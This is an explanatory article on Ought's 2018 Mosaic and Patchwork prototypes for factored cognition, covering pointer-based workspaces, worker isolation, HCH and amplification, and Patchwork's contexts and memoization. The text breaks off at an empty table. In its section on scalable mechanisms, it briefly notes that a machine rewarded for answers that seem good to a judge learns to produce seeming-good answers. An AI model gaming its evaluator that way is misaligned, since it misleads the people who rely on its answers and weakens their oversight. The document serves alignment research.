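# Pointer-based workspaces in Ought's Mosaic and Patchwork prototypes

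## What Ought was testing and what it built

Mosaic and Patchwork are open-source programs for answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released both in 2018. In each, a person works on one question, sees little besides that question, and can hand parts of the work to other people as sub-questions. Both use pointers, short labels that stand for a piece of content, so a worker can pass on a whole book without reading it.

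The programs were part of Ought's research project on factored cognition. In a comment on the transcript of a 2018 talk, Ought defined the term as the research question of whether, and how, people can break complex cognitive tasks into relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces. The people working on the pieces need not understand the whole task. Ought's sample tasks included explaining why somebody in a book did something, comparing two products in detail, and deciding how to invest $100,000 for the most social good. These tasks take one person more than 15 minutes to do well. Ought wanted to know whether enough people, each working for 15 minutes, could together produce a good answer.

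### One small question tree

The simplest illustration is a multiplication problem in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of ways to divide up thinking. A worker, called H for "human" in Ought's papers, receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" in a workspace, which is the record for that one question. The workspace holds the question, a body that starts out empty, and room for a reply.

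H asks sub-questions instead of doing long multiplication. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?" and the answer, 1505700, appears in the body of her workspace. She then asks "What is 50 * 5019?" and gets 250950. She doesn't need to ask about the remaining 1 × 5019, so her last sub-question is "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" The answer is 1761669, which she sends as her reply.

A different worker answers each sub-question, in a fresh workspace of the same shape. The person with 300 × 5019 never learns that the original number was 351, or that somebody else is working on 50 × 5019. If she finds her question too hard, she can ask sub-questions of her own, which adds a level to the tree. Workers pass only questions down the tree and answers back up. Isolation means that a worker knows nothing about the task except what her workspace shows.

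The example ignores the time sub-answers take to arrive, though H has only 15 minutes. Ought could stop her clock while she waits, but then she could keep thinking about the problem and the limit would mean little. It could make her write a simple program in advance for combining the answers, but that would restrict what she can do with them. Ought preferred to stop the clock and also change the worker: one person handles the workspace up to the first sub-question, and someone else takes over when the answer arrives. The first person's unwritten thoughts are lost, which Ought thought was probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes. The workspaces in its 2018 talks have a scratchpad for them. The design therefore isolates successive workers on the same question as well as people working on different questions.

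Each workspace also has a budget. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of her budget to give it, which keeps the tree finite.

### Why the steps had to be small and isolated

Ought was interested in "scalable" machine learning methods, meaning ones whose answers keep improving as more human hours or better learning algorithms go in. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes two obvious ways to train a machine on hard questions and explains why neither scales. A developer could train it on pairs of tasks and solutions, but people have to write the solutions, so human ability limits their quality. Or the developer could reward answers that seem good to a judge, but then the machine learns to produce answers that seem good, whether or not they are. Ought admitted that both were straw men, but it worried that in each case the trainer judges the result and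 has no say over the reasoning that led to it.

In talks in spring 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought proposed to supervise the reasoning as well, which requires recording how people reason. According to the transcript Ought published, the plan was to have people break their thinking into small steps, to limit the information available at each step, and to record what that information was.

This plan relies heavily on isolating each worker. When an expert spends two weeks on a question, her final decision depends on everything she has absorbed along the way. She could not write much of that down, so a machine trained on her notes would get the decision without what led to it. If a different person handles each workspace and leaves after 15 minutes, this unrecorded knowledge cannot build up. The record then contains everything the worker knew about the task, apart from general background knowledge,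 so each step is a usable training example of what she saw and what she did in response.

A person can also inspect steps like these. Any bad outcome would have to come from a chain of steps that people had endorsed one by one, which Stuhlmüller called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point. He later qualified this claim because his talk had conflated the tree of workers with the machine that Ought hoped to train on it. The machine would be a large neural network that copies the tree's answers without going through its steps, so people who want to trust it would need another way to check that it copies the tree faithfully.

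Ought explicitly made three simplifying assumptions about its workers: they want to help, each is available for about 15 minutes and never comes back, and they all have the same background knowledge, roughly that of someone who majored in computer science. Under these assumptions, H behaves like a mathematical function that takes in text and returns text, and the problem becomes designing an algorithm *f*(*x*, *n*) that takes a task *x*, calls H at most *n* times, and gives better answers as *n* grows. Ought knew that real workers differ from one another and have off days, but considered the abstraction useful anyway. Patchwork relies heavily on it, since the program repeats a worker's earlier action whenever the same situation comes up again.

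### HCH, amplification and the open question

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a thought experiment in which the reader has 15 minutes to work and 100 assistants to help. Each assistant is as able as the reader and also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the reader gets the answer immediately. If every assistant has 100 assistants too, the reader has 10,100 helpers, who provide about 2,500 hours of thought in total, although no one works for more than 15 minutes.

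HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the version without a limit. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, described it under his forum name, paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that dates from January 2016. In its example, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he also had the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end.

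Nobody can build HCH, and it is easy to misuse even on paper. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a Hugh who passes every question on unchanged creates an infinite tower in which no one does any work; he has to answer what he can and split the rest. Another commenter asked Christiano how far a finite tree might get, with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day of thought for each. His guess was somewhere around going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers have pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. (A tree of that size takes more than a billion person-days.)

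Amplification gives a question-answerer access to copies of itself, or of a machine it is training, so that the group is more capable than the answerer alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which H answers questions with the help of several copies of a machine X, X learns to imitate the answers they produce together, and H then starts again with the improved X. Training saves computation because a tree that doubles at every level has on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> members after *n* levels, and a fast imitation can replace a whole subtree.

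Christiano and his colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of H and did all the splitting, and the researchers wrote that such experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which is the question Ought took up.

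Ought had reason to doubt that the approach would work. With pointers, a tree of workspaces can in principle run any algorithm, so computing power is not the obstacle. If a tree fails, it is because people who each work for a few minutes could not together devise the right procedure. Stuhlmüller's hardest case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader normally reaches it after dozens of easier exercises, which teach concepts and habits that a worker with 15 minutes lacks. Explicit written structures would have to replace that learning, and he said it was not entirely clear to him how. His other test cases are similar. They include a puzzle that a person gives up on at night and solves in the shower the next morning, and judging whether a politician's statement is true, which people do through small adjustments that they find hard to put into words.

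Ought wrote in *Scalable mechanisms* that it is reasonable to expect the strongest form of the hypothesis to be false. If it were true, a simple arrangement of 15-minute workers could match any institution or tool humanity might ever develop, and years of learning would never be strictly necessary for anything. Ought defended aiming for unlimited scaling on the grounds that it might turn up systems that scale well in practice before they reach a ceiling. Where the ceiling lies is an empirical question, and Ought needed software to investigate it.

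### The programs and the people who built them

The idea of a workspace predates both programs. Stuhlmüller (2017) used it that February in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, while looking for ways machine learning could help people think. The taxonomy followed in March 2018. Stuhlmüller then presented the project at CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, on 25 April, at a joint seminar of DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 24 May, and at the institute again the next day. According to the transcript, Ought had made Patchwork public a few days before. Ought (2018) reported in its 16 July progress update that it had built and released both prototypes since March.

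Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web app in which people create and edit trees of questions and answers. In July it had no automation and no way to divide work among users. Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork, a command-line program. Ought's *Patchwork* documentation describes it as a test bed for HCH and a model for a later multi-user web app. A Patchwork user sees one context at a time. A context is a fixed view of a workspace and the pointers that are open in it. Each action produces new contexts and leaves the old one unchanged. Patchwork stores what the user did in a context and can repeat it without asking.

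Mosaic and Patchwork each implemented part of a single plan. For a practical system, Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* recommends recursion, pointers, editable workspaces that persist after a question has been answered, and caching, which is the reuse of stored actions. Editing was meant to help the workers. In a tree that nobody can revise, one poor choice of sub-questions near the top spoils the whole answer, and Ought had found this hard on the people involved. If workspaces persist, a later worker can repair the damage. Ought acknowledged in the same document that edits to free-form text are hard to automate, but it was inclined to put the needs of human contributors first. Mosaic followed that preference and allowed editing, while Patchwork replaced editing with contexts that never change, which a program can recognise when they recur.

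By July Ought thought that it should perhaps have worked out the concepts on the command line before building a graphical app, and it expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic, its web app. In its update of 31 December, Ought (2018) credited Zak Miller with an overhaul of Mosaic that added a scheduler for assigning work, time budgets, and a bandwidth limit, which caps the number of characters that may enter and leave a workspace. Mosaic still had no automation. Affable, which Derek Elkins wrote in the programming language Haskell, had meanwhile replaced Patchwork. The group trials of 2018 therefore did not use the software that had caching.

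Ought's design notes describe what it intended, for example that a different person should answer every sub-question. Patchwork's code shows more exactly than any of the notes what a worker could do and see, but it does not establish that workers were isolated from each other's contexts. Ought described the program's handling of separate users as hacky and unlikely to survive a real multi-user version, and someone who tries Patchwork alone reads one narrow context after another and remembers them all.

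In July, Ought had only informal sessions to report, in which one person used Mosaic. It wrote that a trial with several users would give evidence, with little effort, of how much harder decomposition becomes under "true isolation" than when one person does the entire breakdown. Ought planned such trials for the following two months with about five participants. Its human scheduler found assigning the work harder than expected, and the online trials, with seven to ten people at a time, had to wait for Miller's automatic scheduler in the last two months of the year.

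## The written design: passing content without reading it

The multiplication example works because both numbers fit into a question, but a book is too long for that. If workers can send each other only plain text, one worker has to put the whole book into a sub-question and another has to read it, so the group can't handle anything larger than one worker can take in. Ought's taxonomy gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. The task is simple, but nobody could get the list to the first worker. Adding people or levels doesn't help, because each worker faces the same limit.

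### Nested messages

Ought's remedy was to let a message contain other messages. H puts square brackets around parts of her question and asks "What is [300] * [5019]?" The next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" The labels #1 and #2 are pointers that start out locked, so she can't see the numbers. She can use a label in another question, such as "Is #1 equal to 1?", without learning the number. She can also unlock #2 and see 5019. Replies can contain pointers too, so a worker can return something far too long to type.

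The brackets are useful when the content is as long as a book, though they only add work when it is two small numbers. Ought represented a book as a linked list, in which each item holds a little text and a pointer to everything that follows. A worker receives the request "Summarize the book #1." She opens #1 and finds the novel's first sentence and the pointer #2, which leads to the second sentence and the pointer #3. She can then pass the rest of the novel to someone else by including "#2" in her request.

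### The cost of reading a book in pieces

The figures in this example are illustrative, not Ought's. Suppose a book of 600,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 words, is stored as a balanced tree of 2,000 passages, each 300 characters long. The top message holds two pointers, one to each half of the book. Each half holds two more pointers, and so on down to the passages. A worker may read at most 400 characters, which is enough for a 100-character question plus either one passage or two 150-character summaries.

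The workers pass the question down the tree. At the bottom, each worker reads one passage and writes up to 150 characters on what the passage contributes to the answer. On the way back up, each worker merges two summaries into one. Reading the passages takes 2,000 workspaces. Each merge reduces the number of summaries by one, so combining 2,000 summaries into a single answer takes another 1,999 workspaces. The merging takes 11 levels, since ten cover only 1,024 passages and 11 cover up to 2,048. At 90 seconds each, the 3,999 workspaces take about 100 hours.

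One person reading 250 words a minute finishes the same book in just under seven hours, so the tree needs about 15 times as much labour. But 2,000 people working at once could finish in 18 minutes (one round of reading and 11 of merging), ignoring the time to hand out the questions. In *Scalable mechanisms*, Ought was willing to consider very large numbers of calls to H because it hoped machines would eventually do most of the work.

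Losing information is a bigger worry than the hours. The final answer has at most 150 characters, and each merge discards about half of its input. A clue from one passage has to get past up to 11 people who have not read that passage. If each of them keeps it nine times out of ten, it reaches the top about 31% of the time.

The single reader can also make connections that the tree misses. Suppose the question is why a character sells her house, and the reason is a letter that arrives 200 pages earlier and doesn't mention the house. The worker who reads the letter has no reason to report it. A second pass could ask about the character's debts, but somebody has to think of that question, and a full second pass takes another 100 hours.

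The shape of the data also matters. If the book is a linked list, each merge has to wait for the merge of everything that follows it, so the job takes about 50 hours however many people help. A clue on the last page can also be lost at any of 1,999 merges.

### Small views need a separate limit

Pointers let every worker in this example read only 400 characters, but they do not enforce that limit. In Ought's book example, one worker opens #1, #2 and #3 in turn, and all three sentences stay in her workspace. She could go on to open #4, #5 and as much of the rest of the book as she has time to read.

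Fifteen minutes is a fairly loose limit. At 250 words a minute, she would read about 22,500 characters, or 75 passages, more than 50 times the allowance in the example. Anyone who then took over her workspace would find all 75 passages open. Keeping views small therefore requires a second rule that sets a shorter time limit or caps the number of characters.

Ought's taxonomy considers several forms of workspace, from plain text and outlines to a computational notebook or a whole virtual machine. For each, Ought wanted to limit the visible portion to a fixed finite size, so that it could treat H's policy, her choice of action in each situation, as finite. With 400 characters and an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 100<sup>400</sup>, or 10<sup>800</sup>, ways to fill the screen. That is too many to list, but the number does not grow with the length of the book. Mosaic's later time budgets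 and bandwidth limit are caps of this general kind.

A screen of fixed size fills up if workers can only add to it. Ought considered giving each workspace a few named slots, called registers, that workers can overwrite. In its example, the question is how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. Slot A holds the volume of a dime, and slot B holds a pointer to a list of five approaches. When a worker has the five approaches carried out, the pointer to the results replaces the dime's volume in slot A. A page display with forward and back arrows works similarly, since each new page is the content behind a pointer and replaces the old one.

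### Why the content behind a pointer never changes

Workers may overwrite a slot, but Ought did not want them to alter the content behind a pointer. It wanted functional data structures, in which every operation creates a new object and leaves the old one unchanged. A worker who sorts the list #1 returns a new list, #2, while #1 still points to the unsorted one. Nested messages are one way to do this, and Ought thought any other functional structure would also work.

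With functional data, which H cannot change, Ought could state her instructions in one sentence: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you," where the agent is the worker who asked the question. If H could change shared data, she would also have to think about everyone else who might be using it. Suppose one worker is looking up the third name in a list while another, in a distant part of the tree, sorts that list in place. The first worker now gives a wrong answer, although she made no mistake and nothing in her workspace explains why the answer is wrong. The second worker had no way of knowing that anyone else needed the original order.

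Fixed content also helps keep workers isolated. If shared content could change, two workers could pass notes through a list that both can open, and neither of their parents would see the exchange. Reusing old work is safer too, because the same pointer always leads to the same content.

Ought needed a way to handle changes in the outside world. It thought it was probably acceptable to treat Google and Wikipedia as fixed when their information changes slowly compared with the time a task takes. A conversation with a user is harder, since every message changes the situation. One option was a special pointer, such as &1, that nobody can copy. A worker who hands it on loses access to it, and it is good for only one message, after which the reply comes with a new pointer, &2. The other option was to start a new top-level question after every message, with a pointer to the transcript so far, and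 rerun the whole computation. Ought chose the second option for its target design and hoped to avoid most of the repeated work by redoing only the parts that depend on the new message.

### What universality proves

Ought sketched two ways to show that a tree with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm. The first relies on the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, which contains an evaluator, a program that runs Scheme programs. Ought expected a version of this evaluator without definitions and assignments to be straightforward to write, because its workspaces closely resemble Scheme.

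The second uses a universal Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. With the right symbols on its tape, it can run any program. Each worker carries out one step. Suppose a worker receives the machine's current state, 4, and pointers to the current cell and to the tape on either side. She opens the cell and finds a 0. Following the table, she writes a 1, moves right and switches to state 7, then passes the new state and new pointers to the next worker. She never opens the rest of the tape, which may be millions of cells long.

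*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a later post, compares HCH with and without pointers and proves more precisely what the pointers add. The proof idealises the person as an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the question's length, and it assumes that a trained machine answers her sub-questions perfectly.

Without pointers, workers cannot pass on a long tape, but they can ask about one cell at a time. To find out what the machine reads after step 1,000,000, a worker asks for the machine's state and the symbols around its head at step 999,999. Those questions lead to others about step 999,998, and so on back to the empty tape, so the full tape never appears in any workspace. This lets the scheme solve at least every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. With pointers, it can solve every yes-or-no problem that some program is guaranteed to settle.

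Ought's point about plain text holds for what workers pass to each other, but a group can compute with a tape that none of its members could read. Without pointers, the problem itself still has to fit in every sub-question, along with the step number. Ought needed pointers to remove that restriction for its books and its million-element list.

Neither proof makes the method practical. A million steps of a Turing machine, at 90 seconds each, would take 25,000 hours of work. More importantly, a worker who follows the table needs no understanding of the problem, because somebody else wrote the program. A similar result for language models has the same limitation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that a model with a bounded window of text can carry out any computation if it appends its output to a sequence as the window moves along it. Their proof uses 2,027 rules, supplied by the researchers,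 to simulate a universal Turing machine.

Ought wanted to know whether the workers could find the program themselves. It noticed that a test of this could easily go wrong, because the algorithm *f* that arranges the calls to H might contain built-in solutions to some tasks. A good answer would then be little evidence of what the workers can do.

The book example has this flaw because whoever set it up chose the passages and the merging procedure in advance. In a real tree, the first worker would see something like "Why did x do y in #1?" and would have to choose a procedure without having read the book. She could open a few pages or ask other workers to suggest approaches. In the bathtub example, a worker asks for suggestions and gets back #2, a pointer to a list of five approaches. Without opening the list, she asks for each approach in it to be applied to the task. Her request would work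 for any list, but if four of the five approaches are useless, she won't find out unless someone checks.

Ought was aware that every worker can do what seems right in her own workspace and the whole computation can still fail, because nobody sees all of it. This also weakens the safety argument for small steps, since a person who correctly replaces a 0 with a 1 has endorsed that step without knowing what the program is for.

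### Networks of Workspaces

*Networks of Workspaces* proposed edits and persistence in addition to recursion and pointers, which is more than universality requires. Ought preferred recursion to iteration, in which workers take turns improving one partial answer, because recursion can imitate iteration more easily than the reverse. Workers needed pointers to handle books and the large objects they created along the way.

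Ought added edits and persistence because plain recursion puts too much responsibility on each worker. She has to split the question well, judge how much to do herself, and make clear how reliable her answer is. The chance that somebody fails also rises with the number of workers. If each of the 3,999 workers in the book example has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the tree will contain about 40 mistakes on average. Most would probably concern passages that don't matter, but one in the last merge could ruin the answer.

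With edits, a worker only has to make one small change. Persistence lets the answer to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" start as "I don't know" and get better over time, as each new worker improves something or passes. When a reply changes, the program sends the new version to the parent workspace and marks that workspace as stale, meaning someone needs to look at it again. If a worker rewords a sub-question, the workspace below it also becomes stale.

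This kind of editing is compatible with Ought's reason for wanting fixed data. A change travels only between a workspace and its direct parent or children, and a person decides at each stage how to respond. But editing makes it harder to pretend that a series of workers is one person who thinks for 15 minutes, since a newcomer sees only the latest version, without the notes others have deleted. Ought suggested dropping the pretence and giving each worker 15 minutes to make a single change.

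Several parts of the plan remained open. In plain recursion, as Ought described it, one particular workspace always needs the next action. In a persistent tree any workspace could be next, and a worker sees only one, so an algorithm has to choose. Ought thought that cycling through all the workspaces might be good enough in theory. Its best guess about budgets was to start each sub-question with a small amount and let the parent add more later, but it was not confident about this. It also had not settled how people would hide content in free-form text. One idea was for the program to name every paragraph, list item and link automatically, so that workers could refer to any of them in a message.

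After this first stage, Ought planned to add interaction with the outside world and then reflection, which lets workers inspect the record of how other workspaces reached their answers. Ought suspected that large tasks would need reflection, but studying a large record is also a large task. If the smallest tree that can do this study is bigger than the largest tree that is safe without reflection, Ought wrote, "we are in trouble". It considered both sizes empirical questions.

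Ought left out pointers to other workers, which would have allowed follow-up questions, because they clashed with edits and because someone who works for 15 minutes builds up little knowledge worth returning to. Ought also postponed meta-execution, an idea of Christiano's that hides even the worker's own question behind a pointer. The worker would see only "What action should we take in context #1?" and would have to open the question piece by piece, down to single letters if necessary. For a long time, deciding on each ordinary action would take a great deal of work, and the workers would need a smoothly running basic system to do it.

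## Patchwork's contexts: what a worker could see and open

A Patchwork session starts when the user types a first question. The program then shows a context, waits for a command and shows the next context. In the transcript of its spring talks, Ought (2018) described this cycle as two functions. The human policy takes a context and returns an action, such as asking a particular sub-question. The transition function takes the context and the action and returns a set of new contexts.

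Ought expected one action to take a person a few minutes at most. Patchwork's scheduler decides which user sees which context, so in principle a different person could take each action. Workers would then be isolated from one command to the next, which is stricter than changing the worker whenever a sub-answer arrives.

### Fields, labels and commands

A context can show four fields, which Ought lists in the README, the short manual that comes with the code.

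| Field | What it holds | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor workspace | The previous version of this workspace, if there is one | Locked |
| Question | The question the worker has to answer | Unlocked |
| Scratchpad | Notes on the work so far | Unlocked |
| Sub-questions | Each sub-question, its answer, and the workspace that produced the answer | Sub-question unlocked; answer and workspace locked |

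A worker who receives a fresh sub-question therefore starts with the question and an empty scratchpad. None of the fields links to the workspace the question came from, so she can't look up why somebody asked it unless the asker put a pointer to that information in the question.

A locked pointer appears as a dollar sign and a number, such as `$12`. Pointers that belong to a sub-question also have a letter, so `$q1` is the first sub-question, `$a1` is its answer, and `$w1` is the workspace behind that answer. When a worker opens a pointer, the program prints the label and the content in square brackets, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`. The content may be text, more pointers or, for `$w1`, an entire workspace.

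The worker has four commands. `ask` creates a sub-question and produces two contexts, one showing her own workspace with the sub-question added and the other starting a new workspace for whoever will answer it. `scratch` replaces everything in the scratchpad, so she has to retype any earlier note she wants to keep. `unlock` produces a context in which the chosen pointer is open. `reply` answers the question. If this was the asker's first sub-question, `$a1` in the asker's workspace now points to the reply and `$w1` points to the finished workspace.

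Square brackets create pointers in `ask`, `scratch` and `reply`, as they do in the taxonomy. The README contains the example `is the list [[a] [[b] [[c] [[d] []]]]] sorted?` The list is a linked list, like the book in the taxonomy, and empty brackets mark its end. The next worker would see something like `is the list $1 sorted?` If she opens `$1`, she finds two more locked pointers, say `$2` for the first item and `$3` for the rest. She opens `$2` to read the *a*, then `$3` and `$4` to read the *b*. Seeing the first two letters therefore takes four `unlock` commands, each of which leads to a new context, and the *c* and *d* stay hidden throughout.

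Since `scratch` also accepts brackets, a worker can put a long note behind a pointer in her scratchpad. Whoever works on the question next sees a label and decides whether to open the note.

### How far the view can grow

Ought does not state in the README whether a pointer that a worker opens in one context stays open in the next. Each context has its own set of unlocked pointers, which suggests that pointers stay open but is also consistent with a program that closes them between contexts. If they stay open, a worker who opens one passage of a book after another ends up with all of them on her screen. If they close, she can't see two answers side by side unless she copies one into the scratchpad.

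The view can grow in either case. Sub-questions are unlocked by default, and none of the four commands removes a sub-question or closes a pointer. In the book example, where a worker may read 400 characters, eight sub-questions of 50 characters each would use up the limit. A worker can shorten the scratchpad by replacing a long note with a short one, but Ought mentions no cap on the length of the scratchpad or of a message. Anyone who unlocks `$1` gets all the text that its writer left outside inner brackets, however long it is.

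Workers can still choose to keep their views small. A worker who has collected too much can pass the rest of the job to a new workspace with a question such as "Which of the reasons in `$a3` fits the facts in `$a5`?" The person who takes over sees only that question at first.

In its talks, Ought treated message length as something to set through instructions to users. The questions and answers in its examples are a sentence or two long, which it called the low-bandwidth setting. Short messages make automation easier, and Ought thought they would also reduce one class of security vulnerabilities in the long run. But it guessed that the right length was at least slightly longer than in the examples, and it wanted experiments with people to inform the choice.

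### Three questions in a chain

A locked pointer can stand for an answer that nobody has written yet, so a worker can use it in another question before the answer exists. The README outlines a case with three questions in sequence but doesn't give their wording. In the invented session below, the root question is "In what year was the designer of Australia's capital born?"

| Command | What the worker's next context adds |
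|---|---|
| `ask What is the capital of Australia?` | The text of `$q1`, with `$a1` and `$w1` locked |
| `ask Who won the competition to design $a1?` | The text of `$q2`, with a label where the city should be; `$a2` and `$w2` locked |
| `ask In what year was $a2 born?` | The text of `$q3`, with a label where the name should be; `$a3` and `$w3` locked |
| `unlock $a3` | Once the answer is ready, `[$a3: 1876]` |
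| `reply 1876` | Nothing further: the reply ends the work on this question |

The worker can type the first four commands without waiting. She needs only the label `$a1` to ask the second question, and that label exists as soon as she has asked the first. `unlock $a3` is the first command whose result depends on what an answer contains, so the program puts her next context on hold there. Delaying work until somebody needs to read the answer is called lazy evaluation.

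The other workers soon have to wait as well. The person with the second question sees a label, perhaps `$1`, in place of the city. She can't name a designer without knowing the city, so she unlocks the label and waits. The person with the third question does the same for the designer's name. Only the worker with the first question can still act. She replies "Canberra", and the second context resumes. The third resumes after the reply "Walter Burley Griffin", and the top context resumes after the reply "1876".

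The chain takes about as long as it would if the first worker read each answer before asking her next question, but she waits once instead of three times. She also reads only a four-digit number and never learns the name of the city or the designer, so her view stays small. Questions that don't depend on each other could go to different people at the same time.

This also makes mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the first answer is "Sydney". The second worker might reasonably assume that the question is about the opera house and reply "Jørn Utzon", who won that competition. The third would correctly reply "1918". The worker at the top then has three sensible questions and a plausible year. She would have to unlock `$a1` to find the mistake, but she sees no reason in her context to do so.

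The worker could finish without reading the last answer. `reply` accepts pointers, so `reply $a3` would pass on the year unread and leave the next reader to open the pointer and wait for the answer.

In its taxonomy, Ought hoped that lazy evaluation would also reduce human work. The system would delay each sub-task until the overall answer required it, then do it only in as much detail as the reader needed. If the worker at the top asks her three questions, remembers the year and replies without unlocking anything, nobody needs to work on the questions. An eager system starts every sub-question immediately, so it might already have used three people's time. In the README, Ought explains laziness only in terms of when a context goes on hold, so it is unclear whether Patchwork's scheduler also holds back questions whose answers nobody has tried to read.

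Pointers make it possible to wait for only part of an answer. Someone who asks for ten results may get a message with ten locked pointers. She can open the third and wait for that result alone.

### One address for identical content

Patchwork keeps messages and workspaces in a data store, which tracks what content exists, what is still pending and who is waiting for it. Every piece of content has an address, and a pointer refers to that address. When somebody adds content that the store already holds, the program returns the address of the original instead of storing a second copy.

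Pending answers complicate this, because `$a1` needs an address before anyone knows the answer. Suppose an earlier worker wrote "Canberra", and the store keeps it at address A. The new `$a1` refers to address B, and the second question in the chain mentions B. When the first answer is "Canberra" again, the program records B as an alias of A. The second question doesn't have to change, because the program redirects references to B.

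To check whether it has seen a context before, the program compares messages. It treats two messages as identical if they print as the same string after it replaces every alias with the original address. A message about a long book contains only an address where the book would be, so the program can compare two such messages without going through the book. Messages can count as different even if a reader learns the same thing from each. For example, "Canberra" differs from both "Canberra." and a message that consists of a pointer to the plain word "Canberra".

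In the later web app, Ought wanted a database to hold the contents of the store and the scheduler.

### Inspecting finished work

Patchwork supports a weak form of reflection. In the Sydney example, a worker who doubts the year can unlock `$w1` to see how the first answer came about. She finds the question, the notes and any sub-questions, whose workspaces she can also open. She can follow the predecessor pointer back through earlier versions. If a version adds a sub-question, somebody must have typed `ask`, and if the notes have changed, somebody must have typed `scratch`.

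`unlock` leaves no such trace in the workspace, because it only changes which pointers are open in the context. Someone who later inspects the top workspace can see that the worker asked three questions, but not whether she opened `$a1`, so they can't tell whether she read "Sydney" without objecting or never saw it. This is a serious omission for a project that wanted to record what information each worker had at each step. The program stores contexts so that it can repeat earlier actions, but workers have no pointer to that history. Ought thought workers would probably need one before they could infer every action. Contexts and actions might then have to become hypertext, Patchwork's format for text with pointers in it.

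Ought also showed a program from the same period that kept a fuller record, a JavaScript port of parts of Christiano's code for ALBA, his earlier alignment proposal. In this program, a workspace is a sequence of observations and actions. A worker types `view` to expand a pointer and `reflect` to get a pointer to the current context. Since `view` is one of the actions, what the worker read should appear in the sequence.

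The taxonomy describes reflection that goes further, in which a worker could ask how much budget a computation spent on each kind of operation, or whether any part of it searched through more than a million possibilities. A worker who has to report the size of a football field could look at the workspaces above hers and find out that square metres would be the most useful unit. Patchwork's links lead down to sub-questions and back to earlier versions, so a worker can see a workspace above hers only if someone gives her a pointer to it.

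A worker who discovers a mistake can't correct the old question, because stored content never changes. Ought suggested asking the question again with a pointer to the first computation, so that the new workers could reuse its sound parts. In the Sydney example, the third answer would be worthless, but a record of how somebody looked up a date of birth might still help. Ought was not sure that this could be as convenient as editing, and was prepared to reconsider allowing edits if it wasn't.

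### Failed answers and missing budgets

Ought warned that anyone who used Patchwork for long would probably find bugs, and that its abstractions were probably too weak for a complete HCH system. One weakness comes from passing around unfinished answers. If a question is malformed, or a worker lacks the budget to answer it, Patchwork cannot mark the answer as failed. It passes on the worker's message as if it were the answer, and the next worker gets "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" In the Canberra chain, a failure on the first question would spoil the other two, and each worker could only pass it on. If a worker never replies, the contexts that have unlocked her answer stay on hold indefinitely.

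Ought considered giving every sub-question two possible successor contexts, one for success and one for failure. The program would create the more likely one and continue from there. If the prediction proved wrong, it would go back, create the other context and discard the work that depended on the mistake. Processors do something similar when they predict which branch of a program will run next.

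The idea extends to the text of an answer. If answers usually have the form "The answer is #1", the program could assume that form and let the asker continue before the answer exists. It could also guess what is behind a pointer. These guesses would reduce the waiting caused by laziness, but they would have to be accurate, because a wrong one could waste several minutes of a worker's time, compared with a few nanoseconds for a processor.

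Patchwork also lacks the budgets that keep the tree finite in the written design. A worker can pass on her question unchanged, and because the program repeats stored actions, it could then keep passing the question on forever without asking anyone. Ought added a check to prevent such loops. Budgets that shrink at every level would make the check unnecessary but would also make stored actions harder to reuse.

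Ought also had not settled what should happen when one user enters a root question that the program is already handling for another.

### Pointers in Mosaic

Miller's overhaul of Mosaic brought its pointers closer to Patchwork's notation. According to Ought's December update, the usability improvements included automatically exporting any text in square brackets. Users could create a pointer just by typing the brackets, which presumably saved them a separate step.

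Mosaic's scheduler had people resolve sub-questions before their parents, so work on a parent question waited even if nobody was going to read the answers. In Patchwork, work waits only when someone tries to read an answer. Ought still listed laziness among the features to combine in a single prototype, along with reflection, speculative execution (the guessing described above) and scheduling by asking the system itself questions.

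Affable, Patchwork's successor, kept a similar command line but stored its state in an SQL database, which other programs can read. Ought expected this to help with reflection later. Elkins also wrote internal documents on what pointers should mean. Ought had not tidied them up but offered to share them with anyone interested.

Mosaic did more than Patchwork to keep views small, because it had a bandwidth limit, but it had no series of fixed contexts showing what a worker saw before each action.

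## How Patchwork reused earlier work

Memoization usually means storing a function's results so that a computer doesn't have to calculate them again. Patchwork treated the worker as the function and her actions as the results. It stored every action a worker took in a context, such as asking a sub-question, opening a pointer or giving the reply that finished a question. Storing the actions let the program apply the workers' method for counting a list to one nobody had seen, whereas storing only finished answers would have let it reuse just the count for a particular list, such as 100 items.

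Before the scheduler shows a context to a worker, it checks whether any worker has already acted in the same context. If so, it repeats that action. It checks the resulting contexts in the same way, and shows one to a worker only when there is no stored action for it. This also reuses finished answers, because the same question about the same content leads to the same actions and the same reply.

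All this depends on Ought's assumption, stated in the README, that H is "a pure function from contexts to actions". A pure function always gives the same output for the same input.

### What locked pointers add

A worker who acts while a pointer is locked doesn't know its contents, so her choice can't depend on them. The program can therefore repeat the choice whatever the contents are. Ought's taxonomy illustrates this with the length of a linked list. A worker asks whether the list is empty. If it isn't, she asks for the remainder (the list without its first item), asks for the remainder's length, and has someone add 1. In Patchwork's commands, the method consists of seven different actions.

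| What the worker sees | What she types |
|---|---|
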